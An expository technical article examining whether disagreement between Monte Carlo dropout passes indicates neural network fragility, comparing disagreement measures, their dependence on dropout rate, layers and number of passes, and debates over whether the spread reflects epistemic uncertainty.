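# Disagreement between dropout passes as a sign of neural network fragility

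## Dropout and the kinds of fragility

Dropout randomly switches off some of a neural network's internal units at each training step, which discourages the network from relying on any single unit. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. If they leave it on, repeated passes over the same input can give different answers. Dropout disagreement is the difference between the answers from such passes, or between one of those answers and the network's answer with dropout off. It is easy to compute, and researchers often read it as a sign that a network is fragile.

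Suppose an image classifier processes the same photograph of a dog ten times with dropout on, and labels it "dog" seven times and "wolf" three times. The learned weights were the same in every pass and only the set of active units changed, so the label for this photograph depends on which units are active. The passes don't show whether the classifier often mislabels dogs, would fail on the same dog in fog, is easy for an attacker to fool, or was trained on data that somebody tampered with, though people call all of these fragility too.

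### Units, masks and margins

A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for dog, wolf and fox become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The class with the highest score is the prediction, and the margin is the difference between that score and the second highest, here 1.

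For each pass, dropout draws a dropout mask, a random pattern of zeros that decides which units are off. The dropout rate *p* is the probability that a given unit is off. If $y_i$ is the normal output of unit *i*, the next layer receives

$$\tilde{y}_i = \frac{m_i}{1-p}\,y_i,$$

where $m_i$ is 0 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise. Dividing by 1 − *p* makes up for the missing units. With *p* = 0.5, a unit whose normal output is 2 contributes 4 in half of the passes and 0 in the other half, so its average stays at 2. Early versions of dropout left the training outputs alone and shrank them or the weights afterwards, which has the same effect, as Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee (2019), in *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, point out. (Several of the older papers also use the letter *p* for the opposite probability, that of keeping a unit.)

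The network that remains under one mask is a sub-model, and the network with dropout off is the full model. A mask flips the label when it changes the scores enough for another class to score highest. In the example above, subtracting 0.6 from the dog score and adding 0.5 to the wolf score is enough. Three flips in ten can occur because the photograph has a small margin, so that modest changes to the scores flip the label, or because the margin is large but the masks change the scores a lot. A higher dropout rate will usually produce more flips from the same network and photograph.

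### From training aid to test

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced dropout as a regulariser, a method for reducing overfitting, in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. A large network trained on little data tends to fit chance patterns in that data and then do badly on new cases. They argued that this happens partly because units become useful only in combination with several specific others. Dropout omits each hidden unit (a unit between input and output) with probability 0.5 every time the network processes a training example. They tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, where the best published result for a plain network was 160 errors. Dropout on the hidden units, together with a limit on the size of the weights, reduced this to about 130. Dropping a random fifth of the pixels as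 well reduced it to about 110.

A network with *n* units has 2^*n* possible masks, each defining a sub-model, and all the sub-models share the same weights. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, describe training as visiting each sub-model very rarely, if at all. Averaging the predictions of all the sub-models would be a good way to predict, but there are too many to run. The full model is a substitute that needs only one pass, which is why dropout is normally off at prediction time. For a network with one hidden layer and a softmax output, Hinton and colleagues showed that the full model gives exactly the geometric mean of the sub-models' probabilities. In deeper networks, the full model is an approximation that works well in practice.

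In the case of the dog photograph, the three passes that gave "wolf" came from sub-models that no one meant to use, each missing some of the full model's units. The full model gives the photograph the same label every time. Treating the flips as a fault of the full model assumes that the sub-models' behaviour carries over to it in some way, and that assumption needs evidence.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave a theoretical reason to examine the sub-models anyway. They kept dropout on at prediction time, ran many passes, and used the mean as the prediction and the spread as an estimate of the model's uncertainty, a procedure now called Monte Carlo dropout. In one demonstration, a real counterpart of the dog photograph, they trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with a dropout rate of 0.5 before its last layer. They then showed it twelve images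 of a digit 1 at increasing angles of rotation, with 100 passes for each. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. For the upright digit, the scores for 1 were well above those for other classes in every pass. Around the middle of the series, the ranges of scores overlapped, so the highest-scoring class in a pass depended on the dropout mask. A single softmax probability can be high even there, which is why Gal and Ghahramani warned against reading it as confidence. However, the demonstration covers only one digit and does not measure how often a wide spread accompanies an error.

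Dropout is also used in fine-tuning, the further training of a network that has already learned from a large body of data, usually on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. In one of Hinton and colleagues' experiments, a pretrained network made 118 errors on MNIST after ordinary fine-tuning and 92 after fine-tuning with dropout. Srivastava and colleagues had worried that the random masks would wipe out what the network had learned in pretraining. This happened when the weights changed in steps as large as those used for training from scratch, but not when the steps were smaller. Since fine-tuning changes the weights, the same mask can have different effects before and after it.

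### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model err. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image and a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that made the network output that label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. On images of digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still labelled 51% of them correctly.

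A much quicker method comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. For each pixel, the attacker works out whether a higher or a lower value would increase the network's loss (the measure of error that training minimises), and then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

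where *J* is the loss, θ the weights, *x* the image and *y* its correct label. Each change is slight, but all of them push the same way, and over hundreds of pixels the effects add up. Random changes push in both directions and largely cancel.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a network trained with dropout that misclassified only 0.94% of ordinary MNIST digits. With ε = 0.25, it got 89.4% of the adversarial digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Training with random masks had given it very little protection against a chosen change to the input. They concluded more generally that dropout does not significantly reduce this vulnerability.

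### Five properties under one name

The possibilities that the dog photograph left open can now be set out more exactly.

| Property | What varies | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Instability under internal noise | The dropout mask, while the input stays fixed | The prediction changes |
| Errors on ordinary inputs | The input, within the range of the training data | The prediction is wrong |
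| Errors on shifted inputs | The conditions, such as weather, sensor noise or a new style of image | The prediction is wrong |
| Vulnerability to adversarial inputs | A small change that an attacker chooses | The prediction is wrong |
| A planted backdoor | The presence of a trigger that an attacker has tied to an answer through the training data | The model gives the attacker's answer |

Dropout disagreement directly measures only instability under internal noise. It requires only the network and an input, whereas measuring the other properties requires correct labels, shifted data, an attack, or knowledge of the trigger. It would therefore be very useful as a proxy for any of them. Whether it works as one has to be tested empirically, and the answer may differ between properties.

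Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put several of these differences into formulas. Let *f*(*x*) be the predicted label for input *x* and *y* the correct one. Ordinary accuracy is the probability that *f*(*x*) = *y*. Corruption robustness is the probability that *f*(*c*(*x*)) = *y*, averaged over corruptions *c* such as blur, snow or compression, weighted by how often they occur. Adversarial robustness takes the worst case instead of the average:

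$$\min_{\|\delta\|<b}\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big),$$

where δ is the perturbation and *b* a limit on its size. They also define a measure of stability, the probability that *f*(ε(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for a slight random change ε to the image. The correct label does not appear in it at all. Dropout disagreement has the same form, with a mask in place of the change to the image, and both measures give a perfect result to a classifier that always returns the same wrong answer. (The "flip rate" in Hendrycks and Dietterich's work counts label changes between slightly different images, relative to an older network. For dropout, the flip rate is the share of masked passes whose label differs from the full model's.)

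In practice, the most accurate network is not always the most stable. Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, fine-tuned 19 transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on two true-or-false tasks and ran 100 passes with dropout on. The most accurate model at the usual dropout rate of 0.1 was right 79.6% of the time and varied moderately between passes, while another showed no measurable variation. A third was right 73.5% of the time with dropout off and 49.7% with it on, about the same as guessing. They write that a model may be "consistently incorrect or inconsistently correct". The exact figures may not be reliable, because one model varied between passes even with dropout off, which should not happen. The study also tracked only the total accuracy of each pass, so flips in opposite directions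 on different inputs could cancel out.

A medical example shows the same gap for single predictions. *RobustSeiz* (2026), a framework for testing software that detects epileptic seizures in brain recordings, includes a score equal to the share of dropout passes that report a seizure. A false alarm that recurs in four of five passes scores 0.8 and counts as confident, even though the patient is not having a seizure.

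Robustness to shifted inputs and robustness to adversarial ones can also improve separately. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, scored networks by dividing their accuracy on altered images by their accuracy on clean ones. Training on ten common alterations, including noise, blur and rotation, raised the average score for those alterations from 0.85 to 0.97, but raised the score against a strong attack that used the network's own weights only from 0.00 to 0.01. Training on examples from that attack raised the adversarial score to 0.42 and left the average for common alterations at 0.85. Laugros and colleagues concluded that the two attributes are independent. That is a little too strong, because although the average stayed the same, adversarial training raised the score for random noise from 0.81 to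 0.95 and lowered the score for reduced contrast from 0.87 to 0.75.

Newer evidence on a much larger scale supports the same conclusion. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 image classifiers and found no statistically significant correlation between adversarial robustness and robustness to either corrupted images or images from other domains, such as sketches, although two earlier studies had found a link. More accurate models did tend to do better both against attacks and on images from other domains. A signal that tracks ordinary errors might therefore be associated with other kinds of fragility across a group of models and still be useless for picking out the individual input that an attacker has altered.

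Backdoors differ more from the other kinds of fragility because an attacker plants them during training, before any user supplies an input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that adversarial training may harden a classifier against small changes without detecting a backdoor in its training set. The ten passes over the dog photograph would be a poor test for a backdoor. If the photograph contains no trigger, the hidden behaviour will not appear. If it does contain one, the passes measure how stable the attacker's answer is, and the attacker has good reason to make it stable.

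## How disagreement between dropout passes is measured

When the dog photograph gets "dog" in seven passes and "wolf" in three, the simplest measure of disagreement is the number of flips. But each pass also produces a probability for every class, and the number of flips doesn't measure how far those probabilities moved. Researchers therefore use several measures, some based on labels and some on probabilities, and the same passes can score high on one and zero on another.

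An example with two classes is enough to compare the measures. Five passes over one input, each with a different dropout mask, give class 1 the probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The first three passes label the input 1, and the other two label it 0. Suppose the full model labels it 1. In the formulas below, *T* is the number of passes, *C* is the number of classes, and $q_{t,c}$ is the probability that pass *t* gives to class *c* (*p* already stands for the dropout rate). The label from pass *t* is $\hat{y}_t$, and the full model's label is $\hat{y}_0$.

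### Counting labels

The flip rate compares the label from each masked pass with the full model's:

$$F = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_t \neq \hat{y}_0],$$

where **1**[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Here *F* is 2/5, or 0.4. The variation ratio, which *Dropout Strikes Back* (2020) defines as 1 minus the share of passes that give the commonest label, is also 0.4. It needs no full model, and it differs from the flip rate only when the full model's label is not the commonest one. If the full model had labelled this input 0, the flip rate would be 0.6 and the variation ratio would still be 0.4.

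Pairwise label disagreement compares the passes with each other:

$$D = \frac{2}{T(T-1)}\sum_{s<t}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_s \neq \hat{y}_t].$$

Five passes form ten pairs, and six of those pairs contain a 1 and a 0, so *D* is 0.6. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, make the same comparison between two separately trained networks and average it over many inputs.

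Another version of the formula is 1 minus the sum of the squared vote shares, here 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48. The result is lower because this version also pairs each pass with itself, and the gap shrinks as the number of passes grows. If average probabilities replace the vote shares, the formula gives the error rate implied by the model's own probabilities, which measures overall uncertainty instead of disagreement. This follows from an observation in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022). For example, five passes that all give the same class a probability of 0.6 agree completely, but the result is still 0.48.

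### Comparing probabilities

The variance of the probabilities measures how far the passes lie from their average $\bar{q}_c$. With more than two classes, the usual practice is to average over the classes as well, as in *Integrating uncertainty in deep neural networks for MRI based stroke analysis* (2020):

$$V = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left(q_{t,c}-\bar{q}_c\right)^2.$$

In the example, the mean probability of class 1 is 0.6 and the variance is 0.052. (Some software divides by *T* − 1 instead of *T*, which gives 0.065.)

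Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the classes:

$$H(q) = -\sum_c q_c \ln q_c.$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. For two classes, it ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to about 0.69, when each has half. In the example, the entropy of the mean prediction, $H(\bar{q})$, is about 0.67 nats, the same as if all five passes had given 0.6. $H(\bar{q})$ can therefore be high either because the passes disagree or because they all give the same uncertain prediction.

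Mutual information removes the shared unsureness by subtracting the average entropy of the individual passes:

$$I = H(\bar{q}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} H(q_t).$$

The five passes have entropies of 0.33, 0.50, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.61, which average 0.56, so the mutual information is about 0.12. If all five passes gave 0.6, the two terms would be equal and the mutual information would be 0. In the Bayesian reading of dropout, the average entropy represents noise in the data, and the mutual information represents uncertainty about the network's weights. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) disputes the second label and describes mutual information as a measure of conflict more than of ignorance. "Conflict" is the safer description of what mutual information measures across dropout passes.

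Mutual information can also be written with the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r) = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{r_c},$$

as the average divergence of each pass from the mean prediction, the form that *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) uses. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Dropout Prediction Uncertainty Estimation Using Neuron Activation Strength*, add up these divergences instead of averaging them. Their values are therefore *T* times the mutual information, and a reading of 1.69 from 100 passes corresponds to only 0.017.

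For just two passes, the usual choice is the symmetric KL divergence, which averages the two directions because KL(*q*‖*r*) and KL(*r*‖*q*) generally differ:

$$d(q_1,q_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{KL}(q_1\|q_2)+\mathrm{KL}(q_2\|q_1)\right].$$

For two passes that give one of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the symmetric KL divergence, which averages the KL divergences in both directions, is 0.91. *R-Drop* (2021) uses this divergence as a consistency loss. In *Adversarial Dropout Regularization*, Saito, Ushiku and colleagues (2017) use it to find inputs near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. They reason that a small disturbance changes the probabilities most there. This is true for disturbances of equal size. If a dropout mask lowers the margin (the difference between the two classes' logits) from 0.5 to −0.5, the divergence is 0.12. If it lowers the margin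 from 4 to 3, the divergence is only 0.015. But masks don't disturb all inputs equally, so an input with a large margin can also have a large divergence if the masks disturb it enough.

The table compares the original five passes with three other sets. It assumes that the full model labels the input 1 each time.

| Class-1 probabilities in five passes | Flip rate | Pairwise label disagreement | Variance | Entropy of the mean | Mutual information |
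|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.052 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.52, 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0.054 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.52, 0.51, 0.51, 0.49, 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0002 | 0.69 | 0.0004 |

The passes in the third row vary more than the original five, by both variance and mutual information, but no label flips. Two of the masks take the network from near-certainty to almost giving a different answer, and the flip rate of zero does not show this. In the fourth row, the masks hardly change anything, and the labels flip only because the input lies almost exactly on the boundary.

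The measures also treat extreme cases differently. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, note that the KL divergence between two passes has no upper limit. If one pass gives a class a probability of 0.5 and another gives it one in a million, the symmetric divergence is about 3.5. If the second probability is one in a trillion, the divergence doubles to about 6.9, although one in a million and one in a trillion are the same for most purposes. A single such pair can dominate an average. Mutual information can't exceed the logarithm of the number of classes, but it stays low when the passes give different distributions that are all spread out. Gillis and Trappenberg also describe a compromise, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two passes with their midpoint and is bounded and somewhat less sensitive.

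### How variance relates to mutual information

Many researchers use the variance because it is easy to compute, and Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, offer an explanation of why this somewhat ad hoc choice works. They approximate the logarithm by the first term of its series around 1, ln *q* ≈ *q* − 1. The entropy of a distribution then becomes the sum of $q_c - q_c^2$ over the classes. When the average entropy of the passes is subtracted from the entropy of the mean, the linear terms cancel, because the passes average to $\bar{q}_c$ by definition. The squares remain:

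$$I \approx \sum_c\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t q_{t,c}^2 - \bar{q}_c^{\,2}\right) = C\,V.$$

The variance is thus the leading term of the mutual information, apart from a factor equal to the number of classes.

For the original five passes, the approximation gives 2 × 0.052 = 0.104, while the true mutual information is 0.117. For the third row of the table, the approximation gives 0.108, while the true value is 0.190. The approximation is poor there because three passes give class 0 a probability of 0.01. The logarithm of 0.01 is −4.6, but the approximation gives −0.99. The first and third rows have almost the same variance, but the mutual information is about 60% higher in the third. Very confident predictions are common in trained networks, so variance and mutual information may rank inputs differently in practice.

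Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, show that the variance has its own justification, which starts from the rule used to score predictions. The logarithmic rule uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and the Brier rule uses squared differences between the probabilities and the outcome. Under either rule, the uncertainty of the mean prediction equals the average uncertainty of the passes plus their average divergence from the mean. With the logarithmic rule, uncertainty is entropy and the average divergence is mutual information. With the Brier rule, uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of squared probabilities, and the average divergence is the variance summed over classes. In the example, the Brier version gives exactly 0.480 = 0.376 + 0.104. Choosing between variance and mutual information therefore means choosing how heavily to penalise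 confident mistakes, and there is no reason to treat either as the true measure of disagreement.

### From single inputs to whole models

All of these measures give one number per input, which an engineer can use to pick out doubtful photographs. A related per-input measure, prediction shift uncertainty, is the average drop in the probability of the full model's predicted class when dropout is turned on. Comparing two networks, or one network before and after fine-tuning, requires one number per model.

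A simple way to measure a network's overall disagreement is to average the values for each input over a test set, but the average may not describe a typical input well. Using a dropout rate of 0.1 on a set of handwritten digits, Yu and colleagues found a mean disagreement of 1.69 and a standard deviation of 5.56. Most digits had very little disagreement and a few had a great deal. Two networks with the same average could differ greatly in which inputs are affected and how badly.

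Another approach is to report how much the accuracy on the whole test set varies between passes, as Caiado and Hahsler did with 200 test inputs. Flips that cancel out can hide most of the disagreement. Suppose that the full model labels 160 of 200 inputs correctly. In each masked pass, every input independently changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, with probability 0.1. The standard deviation of the accuracy is then

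$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{200}} \approx 0.021.$$

Each pass changes the result for 20 inputs on average, and any two passes differ on about 36, yet the spread in accuracy is only two percentage points, which makes the model look stable. Some of the damage shows up in the mean accuracy, which falls from 80% to 74% because there are more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. The spread also depends on the size of the test set, and with 10,000 inputs and the same rate of flips it would be only 0.3 percentage points.

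The spread in accuracy can miss flips even when they aren't independent. Suppose half the statements in a test set are true and half are false. If a network answers "true" to everything under one dropout mask and "false" to everything under the next, its accuracy is 50% both times, so the spread is zero even though every label has flipped.

A network that gives every input the same label in every pass also has a spread of zero, in this case because no labels flip. Caiado and Hahsler infer from the zero spread of one of their models that the masks rarely changed a label. That may be right, but a zero spread doesn't show whether the model had learned the task. Recording the flips for each input, along with the accuracy with dropout off, would distinguish these cases without extra passes.

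### Dropout rate, layers and number of passes

Every measure also depends on how the passes were run, most obviously on the dropout rate. When Yu and colleagues raised the rate from 0.1 to 0.3, mean disagreement more than tripled on handwritten digits, from 1.69 to 5.70, but rose by about two-thirds, from 1.27 to 2.11, when the task was to predict which of five ratings a user would give a film. The effect also varied between inputs: the distribution of disagreement hardly changed for images of the digit 0 but changed markedly for images of the digit 4, which is easy to confuse with a 9. No single factor could therefore convert readings at one dropout rate into readings at another.

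Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, derived the effect exactly for a very simple network that adds up *K* weights, each of which dropout may remove, and learns to output a number with average $\bar{y}$. After training, the variance between passes is

$$\frac{K\,p\,(1-p)\,\bar{y}^2}{\left(K(1-p)+p\right)^2},$$

which for a large network is close to $p\,\bar{y}^2/\big((1-p)K\big)$. With 500 weights and an average of 10, it is 0.050 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.199 at a rate of 0.5. In their experiments, trained networks came close to these values, with 0.058 and 0.214 on one of two datasets. The formula also shows that a network twice as wide has about half the variance, and that a target twice as large has four times the variance. Neither change makes the network's answers better or worse. A classifier's probabilities can't grow in this way, but its scores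 can.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN* (2025) describes a network that reconstructs particle tracks. The researchers trained it at a dropout rate of 0.1 and then ran it at rates from 0.05 to 0.95. Among outputs with the same mean score, the uncertainty kept the same order of magnitude at all rates below 0.3, and they concluded that the choice of rate does not matter. That conclusion is too strong for comparing models, because uncertainty could still change threefold within an order of magnitude, as it did for Yu and colleagues' digits.

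The experiment isolated the effect of the dropout rate at prediction time, since the weights stayed fixed. In most studies the rate changes during training too, so the weights also differ. Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, used the same rate for training and prediction in a network that analyses brain scans. Over rates from 0.2 to 0.6, both the entropy of the mean and the mutual information generally rose with the rate. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) shows maps of dropout uncertainty for a toy problem that change greatly with the dropout rate, the size of the network and the length of training. In that problem, training had converged after about 500 rounds and there was no overfitting until 10,000, so models that fit the data acceptably can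 still give very different uncertainty estimates.

Papers also differ in which layers they mask. Yu and colleagues masked only the fully connected layers near the output of their digit network, not its convolutional layers. If the masks affect only the last layer, every pass starts from the same internal description of the input, so the passes can't reveal instability in the earlier layers. Gillis and Trappenberg report that last-layer dropout takes little compute but recovers only part of the benefit of masking the whole network. Small design details can matter even more. Verdoja and Kyrki trained a network on noisy data whose average was constant. When its last layer included a bias, a constant that dropout doesn't affect, training set the weights to zero and stored the answer in the bias, so all disagreement disappeared. Without the bias, the passes disagreed, and the disagreement grew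 with the dropout rate.

The number of passes mainly affects how precise the estimate is. If the true flip rate is 0.4, the standard error is 0.22 with five passes, 0.09 with 30 and 0.05 with 100. Rare flips are easy to miss, since an input with a true flip rate of 0.05 has a 60% chance of showing no flips in ten passes. Dividing by *T* also makes the variance estimate too low on average, by a fifth with five passes and by about 3% with 30.

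Published advice on how many passes to use differs, partly because the studies measured different quantities. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues found that average uncertainty levelled off at about 20 to 30 passes. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a study of binary classifiers, used 200 passes and obtained much the same results with 50 or 500. But an average over a test set levels off with fewer passes than the values for single inputs. Yu and colleagues trained pairs of networks to predict numerical film ratings and measured how well the disagreement between passes in one network matched that in the other, input by input. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the squared correlation was 0.37 with 10 passes, 0.62 with 50 and 0.68 with 100. So 30 passes may be too few for flagging individual inputs, even where the average has levelled off.

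Raw values from different models are therefore not comparable. Using the same dropout rate, layers and number of passes only partly solves this, because probability-based measures also depend on the scale of the scores, which engineers sometimes adjust after training to make a network less overconfident. Halving all the scores in the five-pass example changes no labels, so the flip rate stays at 0.4, but the variance falls from 0.052 to 0.017, which makes the network look about three times as stable.

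## Whether disagreement shows what a model does not know

If three of ten passes label the dog photograph "wolf", the classifier may have seen too few dogs of this kind. In that case, training it on more of them should make the passes agree. Statisticians use the term "epistemic" for uncertainty that more data would reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, for example when a photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell a dog from a wolf. Researchers who use dropout disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty usually rely on the theory behind Monte Carlo dropout.

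### The Bayesian argument

Bayesian inference treats a network's weights as unknown. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that someone chooses before seeing any data. The training data turn the prior into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data well. The prediction for an input *x* is an average over the posterior:

$$P(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int P(y \mid x, \omega)\,P(\omega \mid \mathcal{D})\,d\omega,$$

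where ω stands for all the weights and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data. If the data say little about inputs like *x*, weights that fit the data equally well can give different answers for *x*. The spread of those answers is the epistemic uncertainty.

Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a large network. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution *q*(ω) and adjusts *q* to make its KL divergence from the posterior as small as possible. Gal and Ghahramani chose a *q* that describes dropout: each layer has a learned matrix of weights, and random columns of that matrix become zero. Minimising the divergence is then the same as minimising

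$$-\int q(\omega)\,\ln P(\mathcal{D}\mid\omega)\,d\omega + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,P(\omega)\big),$$

where *P*(ω) is the prior. The first term measures how badly the sub-models fit the data. Estimating it with one random mask per training example gives the ordinary loss of dropout training. The second term is approximately weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. An engineer who trains with dropout and suitable weight decay is therefore already doing variational inference. It follows that each dropout mask at prediction time draws one set of weights from *q*, and that the variance between passes estimates the epistemic uncertainty.

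The derivation assumes dropout before every layer of weights, but many networks have it in only a few places. Treating the masks as draws from *q* assumes that the network was trained with the same kind of masks. The conclusion about epistemic uncertainty requires the spread of *q* to resemble that of the true posterior, which is a stronger condition. Training finds the best *q* of the chosen form, but even that may match the posterior poorly.

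In one of the experiments supporting this conclusion, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, and tested their predictions far beyond the period of the data. With dropout off, a network confidently predicted an implausible value. With dropout on, the average prediction was still implausible, but the passes varied widely around it.

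In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) tested dropout's approximate posterior, *q*, on a model with only ten weights, where the exact posterior is known. Ten weights allow 1,024 dropout masks, so *q* consists of 1,024 separate points. None of them was the true model, so *q* gave the true model a probability of zero. The KL divergence of the exact posterior from *q* was infinite, compared with 0.8 to 4.2 for several bell-shaped approximations.

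The zero probability is less damaging than it sounds, because any finite collection of networks has the same defect, including collections that work well in practice. A more serious problem is that each point is the learned set of weights with some entries replaced by zero, whatever the data look like, so *q* has many separate peaks even when the true posterior has only one. Le Folgoc and colleagues call the method "essentially non-Bayesian".

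### A dropout rate set by hand

The dropout rate largely determines how much the passes disagree, but the user normally chooses it. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* explains that variational inference adjusts the weight matrices and leaves the rate at the chosen value. Users often base this choice on accuracy. In *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026), for instance, the researchers tried a grid of rates, found that accuracy peaked between 8% and 18%, and used 12.5%.

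The most accurate setting need not give the best uncertainty estimates. Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, trained networks to separate two noisy circles of points. They measured the calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its actual accuracy. Ordinary Monte Carlo dropout had a calibration error of 7.2%. Adding a penalty on uncertainty to the training loss reduced it to 5.4%, and an automatic search over settings such as the dropout rate reduced it further to 3.4%. Accuracy was 96.5% in all three cases, so it could not have guided the choice. (Calibration error concerns the average prediction, so this is only indirect evidence about disagreement.)

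### Osband's objection

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that disagreement between dropout passes need not shrink if the dropout rate is fixed. Suppose an engineer copies every training example a thousand times. If the loss is an average over examples plus a fixed penalty on the weights, the copies do not change it, so training arrives at the same weights and the passes disagree exactly as before. A Bayesian posterior would become much narrower, because the copies would count as a thousand times as much evidence. Osband and colleagues call their result "somewhat contrived", since real data sets do not grow by copying, but it exposes the underlying problem that the dropout rate does not depend on the data.

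The appendix to *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* contains a less contrived example, which corrects an error in a derivation that Osband published in 2016. It uses the simple network that Verdoja and Kyrki also analysed, which learns an average by adding up weights, and it leads to the same formula for the spread between passes in large networks. That formula does not include the number of training examples. With 100 weights, a dropout rate of 0.5 and an average of 10, the standard deviation between passes is about 1, whether the network has learned from ten numbers or ten million. If the numbers themselves have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of their average falls from 0.32 to 0.0003 over that range. The spread between passes also does not depend on how scattered the numbers are. For example, the pairs 9 and 11, and −90 and 110, both average 10 and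 produce the same disagreement.

Osband and colleagues found similar behaviour in a small nonlinear network with two layers of 20 units, where the spread between passes did not converge as they added data. They also proved that this can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between two slot machines by drawing one dropout mask and playing the machine that looks better under it. However long it plays, there is some chance that the mask removes every unit supporting the better machine, so it never stops making mistakes. The proven minimum rate of such mistakes is tiny in a large network, less than one in 10³⁰ with 100 units and a dropout rate of 0.5, but they describe this bound as very conservative and expect poor performance even in large networks.

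For the dog photograph, the objection means that disagreement is a poor guide to whether more data would help. The classifier might be trained on a million more dog photographs and still give "wolf" in three passes out of ten. However, the objection is about how a network's disagreement changes with the amount of training data. With a given amount of data, the passes could still disagree more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

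### Learning the dropout rate

Gal accepted much of this criticism. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, describe a fixed rate as a "degeneracy" of the model. With the rate fixed, training can reduce the spread only by making the weights smaller, and a network with very small weights can't fit the data. Their solution is to learn a rate for each layer along with the weights. This adds to the average training loss a term of the form

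$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{\ell^2(1-p)}{2}\,\|M\|^2 - K\,H(p)\right],$$

where *N* is the number of training examples, *M* is the layer's weight matrix, *K* is the number of inputs to the layer and ℓ is a constant from the prior. *H*(*p*) is the entropy of the two probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, which is largest when they are equal, so this part pushes the rate towards 0.5, especially in wide layers. As *N* grows, the whole term loses weight and the fit to the data matters more, which favours lower rates. Ordinary masks contain only zeros and ones and don't change smoothly with the rate, so standard training methods can't adjust it. Gal and colleagues therefore used masks with values between 0 and 1, most of them close to one end or the other. The name "concrete dropout" comes from the Concrete distribution that generates these values.

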